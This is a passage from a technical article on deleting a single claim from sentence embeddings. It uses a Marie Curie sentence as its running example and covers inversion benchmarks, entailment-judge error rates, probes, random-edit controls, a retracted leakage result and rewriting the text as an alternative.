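Some of this damage comes from the inversion itself, which often alters numbers and places even when the vector hasn't been edited. This is a serious problem for the Curie sentence, whose two claims depend on a place and a number. To measure the inversion's effect, Avitan and colleagues also decoded unedited vectors. A classifier trained on those reconstructions identified people's professions with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the original biographies.

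In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) edited gender in the vectors of 628 shorter biographies and decoded the results. As a benchmark, he also rewrote each biography for the other gender with simple word substitutions, then encoded and decoded the rewritten text. The table compares this benchmark with the vector edits. BLEU and BERTScore both measure how similar the output is to the rewritten biography, and BERTScore does so using the embeddings of the words.

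| Method | Gender words switched | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the text, then encode it | 98% | 79 | 0.98 |
| Shift by the difference between averages | 46% | 61 | 0.97 |
| Match the average and spread | 65% | 60 | 0.97 |
| MUtE, a nonlinear edit | 85% | 33 | 0.93 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31 | 0.93 |

The top row is the best we can expect, and even there inversion keeps BLEU well below 100. The simple shift in the next row has an excellent BERTScore, but it left more than half of the gender words unchanged. Saillenfest explains that such edits change the vector so little that the decoder mostly reproduces the original.

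MUtE switches gender more reliably but can scramble other facts. In one example, the original text described a man with a bachelor's degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. After the edit, the decoded text described a woman with a degree from Mercyhurst College in South Carolina and a doctorate from a university in Pennsylvania. Both states are still there but attached to the wrong schools, a binding error that we would miss if we checked only which words survived.

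Tense, sentiment and gender have plentiful labelled examples and usually apply to a whole text. In these experiments, only Huang and colleagues removed one stated piece of content and tried to keep another, and they measured success by shared words. A test of deletion needs to score each claim.

### A test on the Curie sentence

The parts for such a test already exist. For the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Paris, won two Nobel Prizes", the test could work as follows.

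1. List the claims. The birthplace should go and the prizes should stay. Add important consequences, such as "Curie was born in France", and decide beforehand whether "Curie was born in Europe" should survive.
2. Encode the sentence and decode it without an edit. If the prizes are already missing, this sentence can't show whether the edit preserves them.
3. Edit the vector and decode it.
4. Use an entailment judge to check whether each claim on the list follows from the decoded text.
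5. Split the decoded text into claims and check whether each follows from the original sentence. A claim that doesn't is an unwanted addition.
6. Repeat the test on many other sentences.

The judge should label the claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral, as Eliav and colleagues do. If the decoded text entails "Curie was born in Paris", the claim is still there. If the text is neutral, the edit has deleted the claim. If the text contradicts the claim, by denying it or naming another city, the edit has negated or replaced it. A judge that reports only "supported" or "not supported" would count deletion, negation and replacement as the same success.

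Curie's fame is a drawback here because the decoder may have learned about her two prizes in training and could write them down even if the edit had removed them from the vector. It could also supply Warsaw from its training. Sentences about invented people avoid both problems because the vector is the only source of the facts.

### How far to trust the judge

Li and colleagues tested their judge on 4,567 sentence-claim pairs. The claim belonged to the sentence in 2,411 pairs, came from another sentence in the same article in 1,078 (hard negatives), and came from an unrelated article in the remaining 1,078.

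| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.8% |
| AUC | 0.977 |
| Claims in the sentence that the judge accepted | 98.1% |
| Hard negatives that it wrongly accepted | 16.0% |
| Easy negatives that it wrongly accepted | 10.5% |

The hard negatives matter most for deletion because the removed claim is about the same subject as the rest of the sentence. At a 16% error rate, the judge would mark about one in six perfect deletions as failures. Suppose an edit removes one of a sentence's four claims and preserves the other three. If the judge's errors are independent, its chance of getting all four right is 0.84 × 0.981³, or about 79%. An editor should therefore also run the judge on handwritten remainders to see how often a perfect edit would pass.

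The same error can hide damage, because if the edit destroys the prize claim, the judge may still accept it about one time in six. The judge was especially unreliable on claims of the form "X is a ...". It wrongly accepted 43% of these when they didn't belong to the sentence, compared with 11.7% of other claims that didn't belong. Many were true in the context of the article, such as the claim that Timothée Chalamet is an actor, which the judge scored at 0.9995.

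Cosine similarity takes less computation than the judge, which needs a separate run for each claim, but it can't replace the judge. In the same study, raw cosines were about equal for claims that belonged to a sentence and claims that didn't. Cosine also can't tell an edit that made a claim vaguer from one that made it more specific, because it is symmetric. "Curie was born in Paris" entails "Curie was born in France" but not the reverse, yet the cosine between their vectors is the same in either order.

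### Probes and questions to the model

Decoded text can omit information that is still in the vector. A decoder might leave out the birthplace because the remaining trace is faint, although a classifier could still detect it. The editor should therefore also train new probes on the edited vectors.

The editor could delete the Paris claim from the vectors of sentences that contain it, then compare the results with ordinary embeddings of the same sentences written without it. If deletion worked perfectly, no probe could distinguish the two sets, and the AUC on new sentences would be 0.5. The editor should try both linear and nonlinear probes. Other probes should confirm that the number of prizes can be predicted from the edited vectors as accurately as before.

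The probes have to be new because, after a projection, an old probe that used only the removed direction will fail even if other directions still contain the claim.

If the edit targets a hidden state inside a language model, the editor can question the model directly. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a suitable method for models that process images and text. It replaces the part of a hidden state that lies in a concept's subspace with the corresponding part of another hidden state:

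h′ = (I − P)h + P·h_new

Here P projects onto the subspace and I − P keeps everything else. The experimenters compare the model's answers before and after the replacement. To delete the Paris claim, an editor could take h_new from the model's processing of "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes", then ask the model where she was born and how many prizes she won, according to the text. The answers should match those the model gives after reading only the shorter sentence.

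The different tests can disagree, and the combination is often more informative than any one of them.

| Result after the edit | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Decoded text mentions only the two prizes, and new probes can't find Paris | The edit deleted the claim |
| Decoded text mentions only the two prizes, but a new probe finds Paris | A trace remains that the decoder doesn't put into words |
| Decoded text still places her birth in Paris | The edit was too weak or used the wrong direction |
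| Decoded text places her birth in Lyon | The edit or the decoder replaced the claim |
| Decoded text says she won two prizes in Paris | The city has lost its link to her birth and gained a false one |
| Decoded text mentions neither birthplace nor prizes | The edit removed too much, unless the unedited vector decodes the same way |

### Controls

The most important control is a random edit of the same size. The editor subtracts a random vector as long as the birthplace vector, or projects out a random direction, then decodes as before. If Paris disappears just as often, the decoder is fragile and the choice of direction doesn't explain the disappearance. Razdan and Balamurugan included this control in their test of LEACE. Removing one random direction left the accuracy of new probes unchanged, so losing a dimension doesn't alone explain the drop after LEACE. They didn't generate text after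 the erasure, so the result doesn't show what a decoder would have written.

Another of their experiments shows that a control should also include the edit's other steps. They studied a method that moves hidden states away from a reference point, amplifies the result and applies a fitted matrix. When they left out only the matrix, 285 of 480 responses changed. But the average change in the trait they wanted to suppress was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all twelve combinations of model and trait. A changed response therefore doesn't show that the matrix suppressed the trait. If an edit to the Curie vector subtracts an average embedding, removes the birthplace and rescales the result, the control should do everything except remove the birthplace.

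Sentence length can also affect a probe's result. The Curie sentence has eleven words and its remainder has six, so a probe may detect that the original was longer without detecting Paris. A fairer comparison uses sentences of the same length, with endings such as "who was born in Paris" and "who was born in Rome", and deletes the birthplace from both. If a new probe can still identify the city, some of the claim remains.

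Finally, the test sentences must not be used to design the edit, including when computing averages, whitening, or choosing the layer or edit strength. If someone estimates the birthplace shift from twenty matched pairs and then tests it on one of them, a twentieth of the estimated shift comes from the test pair.

### A leak that looked like a finding

Li and colleagues describe how their pilot study broke this rule. They used 48 sentences to test whether embeddings record the number of claims in a sentence. They trained a probe on all but one sentence, predicted the number of claims in the remaining one, and repeated this for every sentence. This is normally sound, but they had fitted the whitening on all 48 sentences, including the one being predicted.

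A smaller example shows how this can go wrong. Three sentences contain 2, 3 and 7 claims, an average of 4. Subtracting the three-sentence averages from the counts and vectors leaves counts of −2, −1 and 3, and vectors that add up to zero. The third vector is therefore minus the sum of the first two. A linear probe that fits the first two exactly must give the third a value of −(−2 − 1) = 3, or 7 claims after adding back the average. Such a probe predicts the third count correctly for any three sentences, even if their vectors contain no information about claims.

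The pilot's whitening made the vectors nearly perpendicular, and the predictions similarly moved towards the right answers. But the results looked believable, and they seemed to show that newer encoders were better and that whitening helped. With sentence length controlled for, the correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.58 for a modern encoder and 0.14 for MiniLM, an older one. Without whitening, the modern encoder's correlation was 0.44.

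Li and colleagues withdrew these results. Their larger study used separate test sentences and fitted the whitening only on the training set. MiniLM scored 0.49 and the two modern encoders scored 0.40 and 0.46. Whitening made almost no difference to MiniLM and lowered the larger modern encoder's score to 0.35. Someone editing vectors with thousands of dimensions, using only a few dozen Curie sentences, could easily make the same mistake and report a perfect deletion.

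### Rewriting the text instead

An alternative to editing the vector is to split the text into claims, delete the false one, write a new sentence from the others and encode it. This gives exactly the vector the edit is meant to reach, and it may work much better. In Saillenfest's benchmark, rewriting the biographies before encoding them switched 98% of the gender words with little other damage, and no edit to the vectors came close to matching both results.

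Rewriting can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues compared five language models and found that they differed widely in how finely they split the same sentences into claims. The split may also miss the false claim or merge it with a true one. A person or model then has to decide which claim is false. Eliav and colleagues had four reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 split generated text into claims and check each against a source. In 72% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the models correctly judged whether the source supported the whole text. Their accuracy was on average 3.8 percentage points higher than without the instructions to split the text.

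Most of these errors affect a vector edit equally, because its user also has to know which claim is false. The two methods differ mainly in the removal step, where editing the text has clear advantages. A reader can see what has changed, restore a name the deletion removed, and replace "there" with "Paris" if the rest of the sentence needs it.

Editing the vector could still be preferable when the original text no longer exists. The alternative is to invert the vector into a sentence, correct the sentence and encode it again, but inversion might introduce a new error, such as changing two prizes to three, which would then enter the stored vector. Subtraction changes the vector only along one known direction, so it could do less harm if the birthplace shift is estimated well.

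Researchers also edit vectors when they study a model's hidden states. To test whether a model uses a certain direction to represent Curie's birthplace, a researcher has to edit that direction, since removing words from the prompt would change everything else that depends on them. For practical corrections, rewriting the prompt and running the model again is usually safer.

The owner of a search index can test a vector edit on entries whose text still exists before using it on entries whose text is lost. They would rewrite the surviving texts without the false claim, encode them, and compare the search results for the new vectors with those for the edited ones. If the edited vectors bring up different documents, the method isn't ready for the entries without text.
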